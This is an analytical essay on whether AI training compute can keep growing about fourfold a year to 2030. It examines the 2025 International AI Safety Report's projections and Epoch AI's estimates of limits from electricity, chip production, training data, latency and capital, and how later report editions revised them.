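# Data, energy, chips and capital as limits on AI scaling: the 2025 International AI Safety Report's projections to 2030

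## What the report projected and how the argument works

AI scaling is the practice of improving AI models by training them with more computing power and more data. A model learns from its data in one long, continuous computation called a training run. Its training compute is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, used in that run. Since 2010, developers have increased the training compute of their leading models about fourfold a year. Sustaining that growth takes increasing amounts of electricity, chips, data and money.

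The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025 with unusually broad official backing, projected that it was likely feasible for AI scaling to continue at its current pace until 2030. It projected that this pace would "more likely" become infeasible after the 2020s because of limits on data, chip production, financial capital and local energy supply.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chaired the report. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and released it on 29 January 2025. The government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. The report summarizes existing research and recommends no policies. Its discussion of the future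 of scaling (section 1.3, especially 1.3.3) relies heavily on one study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI published in August 2024. Two Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, were also in the report's writing group, so the report's agreement with the study is not independent confirmation.

### Why developers scale

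Developers scale because it has worked, and worked predictably. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text or other data. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers have trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises; they call such curves scaling laws. The version in Epoch AI's study goes back to a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues and goes by the name of the Chinchilla rule. To get the most from a given amount of compute, a developer should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, somewhat shorter than a word. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model.) Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so for N parameters, D tokens and C total FLOP:

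C = 6 × N × D, and D = 20 × N, hence C = 120 × N²

Compute therefore grows with the square of either the model's size or the dataset's size, so ten times the data goes with a hundred times the compute.

Scaling brings diminishing returns. By the exponent Epoch AI quotes, the part of the loss that scale can remove is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.35th power of model size. A training run with 10,000 times as much compute would produce a model with 100 times as many parameters, and about a fifth of that removable loss would remain. The value of this improvement depends on which abilities come with it, and a loss curve doesn't show that. Bengio gives the example of adding large numbers, which language models could do once they reached a certain scale and users prompted them to work step by step. The scaling laws have held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute, but they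 are patterns observed in data, and no theorem guarantees that they hold beyond the tested range.

### The growth rates and what they add up to

The report has five yearly growth rates for cutting-edge models:

- compute for pre-training: 4x
- size of the pre-training dataset: 2.5x
- energy for the chips during training: 3x
- algorithmic efficiency, meaning the same performance from less compute: 3x, with higher uncertainty
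- hardware efficiency: 1.3x

These growth rates are fairly consistent with each other. If compute grows 4x while hardware becomes 1.3x more efficient, energy use has to grow by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3x. The data rate looks a little high. Under the Chinchilla rule, 4x the compute calls for only 2x the data, and elsewhere in the same section the report gives data growth as tenfold every three years, or about 2.15x a year. Most of the growth in compute comes from companies buying more chips, and only a small part comes from better hardware.

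The International AI Safety Report uses the 4x trend to project training compute of roughly 100 times GPT-4's by the end of 2026 and around 10,000 times by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) in training, so the projections are about 2e27 FLOP and 2e29 FLOP.

At 4x a year, training compute grows 100x in 3.3 years and 10,000x in 6.6 years. Counted from GPT-4's release, it would reach those levels in the summer of 2026 and late 2029. Counted from the end of 2023, it would grow only 64x by the end of 2026, so 100x is a fair round number. Epoch AI reaches the 2030 figure from a different starting point. The largest runs by August 2024 used on the order of 5e25 FLOP, and six more years at 4x multiply that by 4,096, which again gives 2e29.

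Epoch AI compares the jump from GPT-4 to a 2e29 FLOP training run with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was also a factor of 10,000. OpenAI released GPT-2, trained with about 2e21 FLOP, in 2019 and GPT-4 four years later. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 2e29 FLOP run would mean a model with about 40 trillion parameters trained on about 800 trillion tokens. The report also projects that better algorithms will make training about 27 times more efficient by the end of 2026 (3x a year for three years). A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would then be equivalent to one with about 2,700 times GPT-4's compute using 2023 algorithms.

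### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the case for feasibility looks like this:

1. The largest training runs grow 4x a year, which leads to about 2e29 FLOP by 2030.
2. Electricity, chip production, data and the speed of communication between chips each permit a run of at least that size by then.
3. The scarcest of these inputs sets the largest feasible run. It is the binding constraint.
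4. Companies keep investing.

The trend is a matter of record and the rule about the scarcest input is close to a truism, so the weight falls on the physical limits and on the money. For the physical limits Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each would allow in 2030:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of the 2e29 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 to 10 |
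| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 | 0.5 to 25 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million | 0.3 to 1,000 |
| Latency (delays in computation and communication) | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million | 15 to 500 |

Three of the four ranges start below the target, and only the range for latency lies entirely above it. These are 80% confidence intervals, so Epoch AI gives about a one in ten chance that the true limit is below the low end. The low ends describe cases where several things go badly at once, such as data centers getting power slowly, chip packaging and memory production lagging, or images and video adding little to the stock of text.

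Treating each range as a bell curve in orders of magnitude gives a rough estimate of the chance that all four limits permit the training run. The target is exactly in the middle of the electricity range, so the chance that electricity permits the run is 50%. The chance is roughly 80% each for chips and data, and close to 100% for latency. If the four limits were independent, the chance that all of them permit the run would be about one in three. Epoch AI's model links some of them, since an investment boom that funds chips will probably fund power too. This raises the joint probability, though it can't exceed the 50% for electricity.

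That is well short of the "very likely" in Epoch AI's introduction because the estimates of supply are deliberately conservative: the electricity range assumes no expansion beyond what utilities and independent analysts forecast, and the data range leaves out synthetic data, which AI models produce. A company that ordered new power stations three to five years ahead could exceed the table's figures. "Feasible" here means feasible for someone prepared to pay a great deal, so the argument about electricity and chips depends on the premise about investment.

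The same numbers show why the report expresses more doubt about growth after 2030. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would lead to 3.2e30 FLOP, above the top of the electricity range for 2030, and a third year would exceed the top of the chip range. Supply would also have grown by then, but it would have to grow very fast to keep up.

### Can, will, and what for

The 2025 International AI Safety Report claims only that developers can scale this far, not that they will or that models will improve as much as they did before. It adds that continued growth "is not guaranteed". Right after giving the 10,000x figure, it says it is unclear how so much compute would translate into capabilities and whether the economic returns would justify the expense.

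Epoch AI also leaves the investment decision outside the scope of its study. Its researchers find it plausible that companies will pay, and they point out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, a potential gain that could justify investment in the trillions. In a footnote, they estimate that the hardware for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the run lasts six months instead of three.

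The 2025 report describes a disagreement among researchers about how far scaling can improve AI capabilities. Some expect that scaling, with refinements of existing techniques, could bring AI to human level on most cognitive tasks. Others think deep learning lacks causal reasoning and common sense, and that more compute won't supply them. Bengio's note at the front of the report adds that, after the writing ended in December 2024, OpenAI announced strong test results for a model called o3. Those results came partly from extra computation during inference, when a trained model produces answers. If adding computation at inference keeps improving results, capabilities could rise even if training runs stop growing at 4x a year.

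The executive summary of the 2025 International AI Safety Report lists capital as a potential bottleneck, alongside data, AI chips and local energy capacity. Section 1.3.3 gives numbers for data, energy, chips and communication between chips, but no estimate for capital. It mentions money only as a condition. Chip production is unlikely to stop scaling before 2030 "if investment is sustained", and energy probably won't either, "depending on investment and policy decisions". The one price in the report is in an earlier section, which projects that pre-training compute will cost more than $1 billion for some models by 2027. The argument therefore assumes that capital, which the report itself names as a possible limit, will not stop scaling. That is a big assumption, because Epoch AI estimated that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5x a year, and six years at that rate would multiply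 it by more than 240.

### What the later editions kept, changed and dropped

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first follow-up, the *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, in October 2025 and did not repeat the projection to 2030. They attributed many of the biggest recent gains to more computation during inference and to work done after pre-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward correct answers. They still considered pre-training important, and noted that the four models with the largest training runs to date had all come out in 2025. Training compute therefore continued to grow, but it no longer accounted for most of the visible progress.

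In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the central judgment that exponential growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency remains technically feasible until around 2030, again citing Epoch AI's work. They raised the growth rate of training compute from 4x to about 5x a year. Over six years, the higher rate produces nearly four times as much compute as the lower one. For algorithmic efficiency, they replaced the single figure of 3x with a range of 2x to 6x.

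The chapter on capabilities by 2030 no longer includes the milestones of 100 and 10,000 times GPT-4. It now gives two figures that don't match. Its summary says that supplies of energy, chips and data leave room for the largest training runs to use 125 times as much compute by 2030, while the body says the 5x annual trend leads to roughly 3,000 times today's compute by then. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures probably use different start or end years. The same chapter puts the largest existing runs above 1e26 FLOP. Starting from 1e26, 3,000-fold growth gives 3e29, which exceeds the 2025 report's target, while 125-fold growth gives about 1.3e28, which falls short by a factor of 16.

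The biggest change is that Bengio and colleagues now treat diminishing economic returns as a separate bottleneck. They estimate that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They warn that if these investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut back sharply, which would slow the 5x trend. They also observe that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. Investment could therefore hold up while the largest training runs stall, a possibility that the phrase "if investment is sustained" does not cover. Epoch AI had assumed that a company would devote about 80% of its computing power to training.

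The 2026 edition is more guarded about the years after 2030. The 2025 edition judged the pace of scaling more likely to become infeasible then, whereas the 2026 edition reports that "some experts" expect data, chips, capital and energy to become harder to obtain, and that researchers may find ways around the shortages. For the period up to 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Shortages of computing resources or a drop in investment help cause the stall, and bottlenecks in hardware, data and energy contribute to the slowdown. Only the scenario in which progress continues explicitly rules out substantial limits on compute and data before 2030. The 2026 edition describes all four scenarios as plausible and reports little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

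## Electricity and chip production

The case for feasibility is weakest on electricity, which leaves no margin for the 2e29 FLOP target. Epoch AI calculated the power such a run would need by scaling up a run whose hardware was public, Meta's training of its language model Llama 3.1 405B. That run used about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Including its share of the other processors, networking, cooling and power distribution brings the total to 1,700 watts per chip, so the cluster needed 27 MW.

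A 2e29 FLOP run is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to hold its power demand down:

- Chips become more efficient. Computation per watt has improved about 1.28x a year, which gives 4x by 2030.
- Developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 do twice as many operations per second.
- Runs last longer. Their length has grown 20% a year, which gives 3x by 2030, or about seven months against Llama's 72 days.

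5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200, and 200 × 27 MW ≈ 6 GW

The first two changes save energy, while a longer training run uses the same amount over more time. Longer runs are also the weakest of the three assumptions, because a company that trains for seven months ends up with a model built on seven-month-old methods. If runs stayed at 72 days, reaching the target would require 17 GW.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives a lower figure, stating that at current growth rates the largest training runs in 2030 "will need" 1 to 5 GW. Epoch AI gives the same range for the power supply that one data center campus could have by 2030. The low end comes from Amazon's 960 MW contract with a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end from the 5 GW campuses that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning. The Safety Report seems to have presented Epoch AI's estimate of supply as an estimate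 of demand.

This makes it look as if one campus could supply the needed power. By Epoch AI's numbers, 1 GW is enough for a training run only a twentieth of the target size, and 5 GW is enough for the full run only if it lasts more than 300 days. The report's own energy growth rate of 3x a year also implies more than 5 GW. After six years, a run would use 729 times as much energy as Llama's, which averages 6.6 GW if the run lasts three times as long.

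Epoch AI later redid the forecast in *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. By then the largest training runs drew more than 100 MW. The new forecast was that they would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, with demand growing 2.2x to 2.9x a year. This is higher than the earlier forecast partly because the researchers expected the length of runs to grow only 10% to 20% a year, since many already exceeded 100 days. They forecast only demand, and warned that suppliers might not be able to meet the upper end. They added that developers who can't make runs longer might accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters.

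### Why the limit is local

A 6 GW training run would use half a percent of the generating capacity the United States had when Epoch AI did its study, which was about 1,200 GW. Delivering that much power to one place is the hard part. Aluminum smelters, among the most power-intensive factories, draw around 1 GW. Few power stations could supply 6 GW even if they had no other customers, and most have already sold much of their output under long contracts. When Amazon wanted 960 MW from the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 MW it was already buying, arguing that the deal evaded shared grid costs.

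A power plant ordered for 2030 could be finished years before it is connected to the grid. A company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but in 2024 new plants waited about five years on average for a grid connection. Transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and transformers took up to two years to arrive.

One way around this is to generate power off the grid. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI (now SpaceXAI) ran its first Memphis data center, Colossus, on mobile generators because the local grid had too little capacity. For its second, the company put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which tracks the site through satellite images and company filings, reports that the first 239 MW of computing equipment was running in October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing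 began.

Another way is to train one model at several sites, each with its own power supply. The sites work on separate batches of data and exchange updates after each batch. Epoch AI judged the resulting delays tolerable. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

Epoch AI estimated that one developer could gather 8 GW this way for a single training run in 2030. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and 15% annual growth would raise that to 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run.

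The power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to both. If total capacity grew 10% a year, only about 11 GW would be left for AI, and one run would get less than 3 GW. At 30% growth, one run would get about 35 GW. This largely explains why Epoch AI's range for distributed training is as wide as 2 to 45 GW.

So far, capacity for AI has grown faster than the central estimate. By late 2026, the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks had 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment alone, and 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. Most of the sites are in the United States, and the count is far from complete. Even so, their capacity is already between half and two thirds of the 30 GW that the 2024 study allowed for American AI in 2030. According to the white paper with EPRI, more than 50 GW is plausible by 2030. With the same shares as before, one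 training run could use about 13 GW of that 50 GW.

### The largest sites

Individual data centers have grown quickly too. These were the five largest in late 2026:

| Data center | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
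| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |

The order of the top two is uncertain. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW, and about one in five power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Even so, with overhead included, at least one campus had passed 1 GW, the low end of the range for 2030, more than three years before that date.

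Colossus 2 suggests that efficiency is improving at best about as fast as the assumed 4x gain requires. It uses about 845 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, or 1,000 to 1,270 watts with typical overhead, compared with 1,700 watts for the chips that trained Llama. That is an improvement of 1.3x to 1.7x since mid-2024, whereas the assumed rate of 1.28x a year would have produced about 1.75x.

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3x a year. The estimate uses only ten observations, and when the researchers varied the data within its likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Both rates are faster than before. *AI Supercomputers* reports that the power of the leading machines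 doubled every 13 months up to 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that their performance doubled every nine months.

A pause in growth is now likely, because Epoch AI expects no site with meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to trend after that, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion open, but at the end of October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Prometheus is also late. In January, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected Prometheus to pass 1,360 MW by late 2026. It has about 1,000 MW, even with a generous allowance for overhead.

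The largest site now planned is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. If the power of the largest site had kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's level, it would be above 4 GW by then. Companies have taken sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so there is still time to build larger ones. But a 6 GW training run in 2030 would need several campuses, or one that isn't yet in Epoch AI's database.

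### Memory, packaging and the number of chips

An AI chip depends on three things that are hard to get. The first is logic dies, which do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cuts them from silicon wafers made in its most advanced plants. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the logic die so that it doesn't have to wait for data. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory on a common base. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

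Wafers limited AI chip production less than packaging and HBM did. The 2 million H100s forecast for 2024 would have used about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. HBM, however, was nearly sold out until 2026, and a new packaging plant needs complex machines from many vendors and specially trained staff. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, chip designers who need more wafers can outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Almost no one outside AI buys HBM or CoWoS, so chip designers can't get much more of them this way.

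Memory may now be a tighter limit than packaging. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of these companies' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. The rise may reflect scarcity, but newer chips also carry more memory.

For its projection, Epoch AI assumed that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and memory, and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Under these assumptions, the computing capacity added each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times the amount added the year before.

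The target of a 2e29 FLOP training run requires almost 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 2e15 8-bit operations a second, and if it achieves 40% of that in practice, 20 million of them will finish the run in about five months. If one developer holds a fifth of the world's chips, the world needs about 100 million in total.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips available to a *single* training run in 2030 is also 100 million, enough for 9e29 FLOP. This estimate already excludes the chips owned by competing developers, each of which would own between 10% and 40% of the world's stock, and the chips needed to serve users. If the developer owns 20% of the stock and trains on 80% of its chips, the estimate implies a world total of around 600 million.

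The assumption that a developer uses 80% of its chips for a training run comes from a rule of thumb. If serving the current model takes about as much computing power as training it did, and the next training run is four times larger, that run gets four-fifths of the total. Using only 40% of the chips would halve the largest possible run. The electricity estimate also uses the 80% assumption.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report states that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030. This figure is within Epoch AI's range but more than double its median of 45,000, and the report gives it without a range. The difference doesn't affect the report's conclusion, since the trend requires only a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

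Chip production has kept up with the projection. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, within the assumed range of 1.9x to 2.9x, after growing about 6x in 2023. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The stock has to grow only 1.5x a year to reach 100 million by the start of 2030. If it grows 2.5x a year, it will reach that level in the autumn of 2027.

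There are faint signs of a slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may just reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. But shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The assumption about one developer's share has proved less accurate. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, an average of 14% each. But three of the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only 20% to 30% of the world's capacity that year, or at most 10% each on average. If one developer has a 10% share, the world needs 200 million H100-equivalents rather than 100 million. At growth of 2.5x a year, it would have them by mid-2028, which is still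 early enough.

If training runs grow 4x a year while the stock of chips grows 2.5x, each year's largest run has to use 1.6x as much of the stock's capacity as the previous year's, either by running longer or by using a larger share of the chips. Developers can do that for some years because they start from a small fraction of the stock, but they cannot do it indefinitely.

### Can developers pay their way round the power limit?

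Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power was likely to limit scaling first, followed by chips, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* still calls power a key constraint. But the 2024 study also has the best numbers for the opposite view, that developers could pay for the power they need. An H100 cost about $30,000. Building enough gas-fired capacity to run it would cost $1,500 to $4,000, depending on whether the plant captures its carbon, and operating the plant would cost another $2,000. Paying for all its own power stations would therefore add at most 20% to a developer's hardware bill, and few companies would leave chips idle to save that much. By 2030 the added cost would rise to about 40%, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient.

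The United States has also added power at this scale before, with a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. Many companies can build power plants, whereas chip production depends on a handful of firms and very specialized labor. On this view, chips are the harder limit for a buyer with enough money, and power looks like the first limit only because Epoch AI assumed that nobody would build more capacity than utilities and analysts already forecast.

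This is right about cost, I think most readers would grant, but cost was never the main obstacle.

Spending more does little to shorten a five-year grid connection queue. On-site gas turbines need pipelines, which the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, named as a possible obstacle. Epoch AI's estimate also assumes that developers plan three to five years ahead, so anyone who wants new supply for 2030 has to commit between 2025 and 2027. Colossus 2 shows that a company can overcome the limits of the local grid by spending more at a scale of about 1 GW, but no company has yet done so at 5 GW.

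Developers also need permission to build, which money doesn't guarantee. The 2025 International AI Safety Report mentioned this only as "policy decisions". Epoch AI discussed political obstacles to power plants, pipelines and transmission lines, and thought government support might overcome them. Since then, much of the resistance has been local and aimed at the data centers themselves. TechSpot reports complaints about noise, water use and strain on regional grids. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission put off a decision on an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt.

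The buildout is large enough to absorb many setbacks of this kind. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, counted 574 US data centers under construction and 2,613 planned in November 2026. The planned figure probably includes some projects that nobody will build, such as what GlobeSt calls "phantom data centers", whose backers ask for grid capacity without firm construction plans. A developer that one town turns away can usually try another, but this is much harder for the largest campuses because few places have enough power. NextEra's chief executive said in 2024 that sites for 1 GW existed but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. Local refusals are therefore a bigger obstacle to one 5 GW campus than to five 1 GW campuses, and they make it more likely that the largest training runs will have to be spread over several sites.

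## Training data and communication between chips

Even if a developer had all the power and chips it wanted, the amount of training data and the time chips spend waiting for one another would still limit its training runs.

On data, Bengio wrote in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that demand was growing fast enough to exhaust human-written internet text by 2030, but that there was "likely enough" data of all kinds to keep scaling until then. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a way to check this. It turns the formula for training compute, C = 6 × N × D, into one that depends only on the number of tokens, D:

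C = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines cover, has about 500 trillion tokens of text. By this formula, that is enough for a training run of about 8e28 FLOP, less than half the 2e29 FLOP target for 2030, which needs about 800 trillion tokens.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of text from the size of Google's index, which it put at 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full simulation gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mostly because the number of pages is uncertain.

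The researchers then corrected this estimate for quality and repetition. Much web text is junk, and they thought developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without hurting the model. But a model can train on the good part several times, which they counted as worth up to five times as much data. These corrections left about 400 trillion tokens, and they expected the largest training runs to use all of them between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers overtrain their models (use more tokens per parameter than the rule specifies, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run), this would happen about a year earlier.

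The datasets developers disclose are roughly on that schedule. The largest in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. A year later, Qwen 3 had 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout had 40 trillion, according to Vladimir Nesov's 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, reports that datasets had recently been growing 2.7x a year. At that rate, they would grow from 40 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in a little over two years, by late 2027.

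### Images, video and repeated passes

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI filled the gap mainly with pictures. It counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet, and took each image or second to be worth 22 tokens of text. The 22 comes from one very compact way of encoding images, and the researchers considered anything from 2 to 290 possible. They also expected the stock of web text to grow by half by 2030. The 0.3 × D² formula shows how much depends on these guesses:

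| Data | Tokens (trillions) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web text, 2024 | 500 | 8e28 |
| The same text after 50% growth | 750 | 1.7e29 |
| 2024 text plus images and video at 2 tokens each | 540 | 9e28 |
| 2024 text plus images and video at 22 tokens each | 940 | 2.7e29 |
| 2024 text plus images and video at 290 tokens each | 6,300 | 1.2e31 |

Growth of the web alone nearly reaches the target. Images and video either add almost nothing or support a run 60 times larger than the target, depending on the rate used to convert them to tokens, which nobody has measured well. In its summary, Epoch AI says that images and video each add as much as text, but at its central guess of 22 tokens apiece, they add that much only when combined. Villalobos and colleagues counted far more visual data, about 1,650 trillion tokens, and still concluded that it was too little to prevent a bottleneck.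 *AI in 2030* estimates that multimodal data might expand the stock of public data tenfold or more.

Token counts also don't show whether training on video helps a model write or reason, and Epoch AI found little research on this. So the claim that there is "likely enough" data is reasonable, but text that people have yet to write supports it better than video does.

Bengio adds that multimodal data could support runs a thousand to ten million times larger than GPT-4's, "which requires roughly ten times the data". This can't be right under the Chinchilla rule, by which ten times the data supports only a hundred times the compute. A run 1,000 times larger needs 32 times the data, one 10,000 times larger needs 100 times, and one ten million times larger needs more than 3,000 times. The tenfold figure may be a garbled version of Epoch AI's remark that images and video would allow *training runs*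 ten times larger.

The easiest way to get more from a limited supply of text is to train on it repeatedly. Up to four passes are nearly as good as new data, after which the gains fade quickly, according to 2023 research summarized in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how to train on a fixed dataset with unlimited computing power. It matched its baseline with 5.17 times less data by using stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its data, and combining the predictions of several separately trained models. If the saving held for the largest runs, text alone would be enough. But the paper measured it on 200 million tokens, and the target run needs four million times as many.

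Running out of data would not stop scaling completely. A developer can still train a bigger model on the same tokens and accept a smaller improvement for the money.

### The dispute over synthetic data

Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range, although it could matter more than everything in the table. Quantity isn't the difficulty, since OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year.

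Training on such text could cause "model collapse", which Wang (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, describes as a model losing information about the original data after training repeatedly on mostly its own output. According to theoretical work cited in *RePro* (2025), the loss is greatest for rare knowledge. As countermeasures, Bengio lists mixing in natural data, having a model rate the quality of the text, and training on bad examples labeled as such. The experiments that produce rapid collapse train each model on its predecessor's output, which a developer with an archive of human text doesn't need to do.

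Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They had a language model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style and write new textbook-like chapters. At the larger dataset sizes, a mix of one third rewritten text and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than natural text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. They saw no sign of collapse with rewritten text but did see the predicted pattern with mixtures containing textbooks.

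This result supports using synthetic data as a supplement. It is weaker evidence about the largest training runs, because larger models in the study tolerated less synthetic text than larger datasets did. The natural text was also unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning that developers already do. The study covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so it doesn't test what happens over many generations.

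A more radical experiment dropped web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026), from PleIAs and several universities, turned about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this material beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points, even after those models got extra training in answering questions. It came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on hundreds of times more tokens. It lagged well behind on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect, because rewriting an article many times helps a model learn its contents but adds no facts from articles outside the original set.

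Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A developer can generate thousands of solutions to a programming problem, run the tests, and keep the ones that pass. Epoch AI thinks the approach extends to other kinds of work, since judging a research paper or a story is easier than writing one. Bengio is more doubtful about fields such as medical research, where checking an answer can take months of experiments.

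Reinforcement learning relies heavily on such checks, and it can turn a small amount of human-written data into far more training data. *AI in 2030* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning training used perhaps tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers. From these the model generated trillions of tokens to learn from. Nesov doubted in 2025 that this could replace pre-training. He pointed to a study in which models trained this way did better than the original models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. That would mean the training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. The methods had been public for only a few months then, and by September Epoch AI was reporting that more compute for reinforcement learning kept improving the results.

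Epoch AI estimated that generating synthetic text good enough for pre-training would take about as much compute as the training itself. A developer with 2e29 FLOP available would then have about 1e29 left to train the model. Making up for a shortage of data this way would therefore require more chips and power.

### Sparse models need more tokens

All these calculations assume a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many leading models are now sparse, usually with a mixture-of-experts design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Sparsity gives a better model for the same compute, but Nesov argued that it also brings the data limit much closer.

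Training compute depends on a model's active parameters, those each token passes through. If the best sparse model has fewer of them, training it with the same compute takes more tokens. Nesov starts from 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta measured for Llama 3 and twice the Chinchilla figure. According to January 2025 research he cites, a model that activates one in 32 of its parameters needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. That makes 240 tokens per active parameter, and the formula becomes C = 0.025 × D², where C is training compute and D is the number of training tokens.

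Nesov calculated that a 4e27 FLOP run, which he thought possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens, and that a 5e28 FLOP run in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion. By the same formula, the 2030 target would need about 2,800 trillion tokens instead of 800 trillion, and the whole indexed web would support a run of only 6e27 FLOP. Epoch AI had raised this possibility in a footnote, estimating the effect at a factor of ten or more in compute, but set it aside because researchers understood sparse models poorly.

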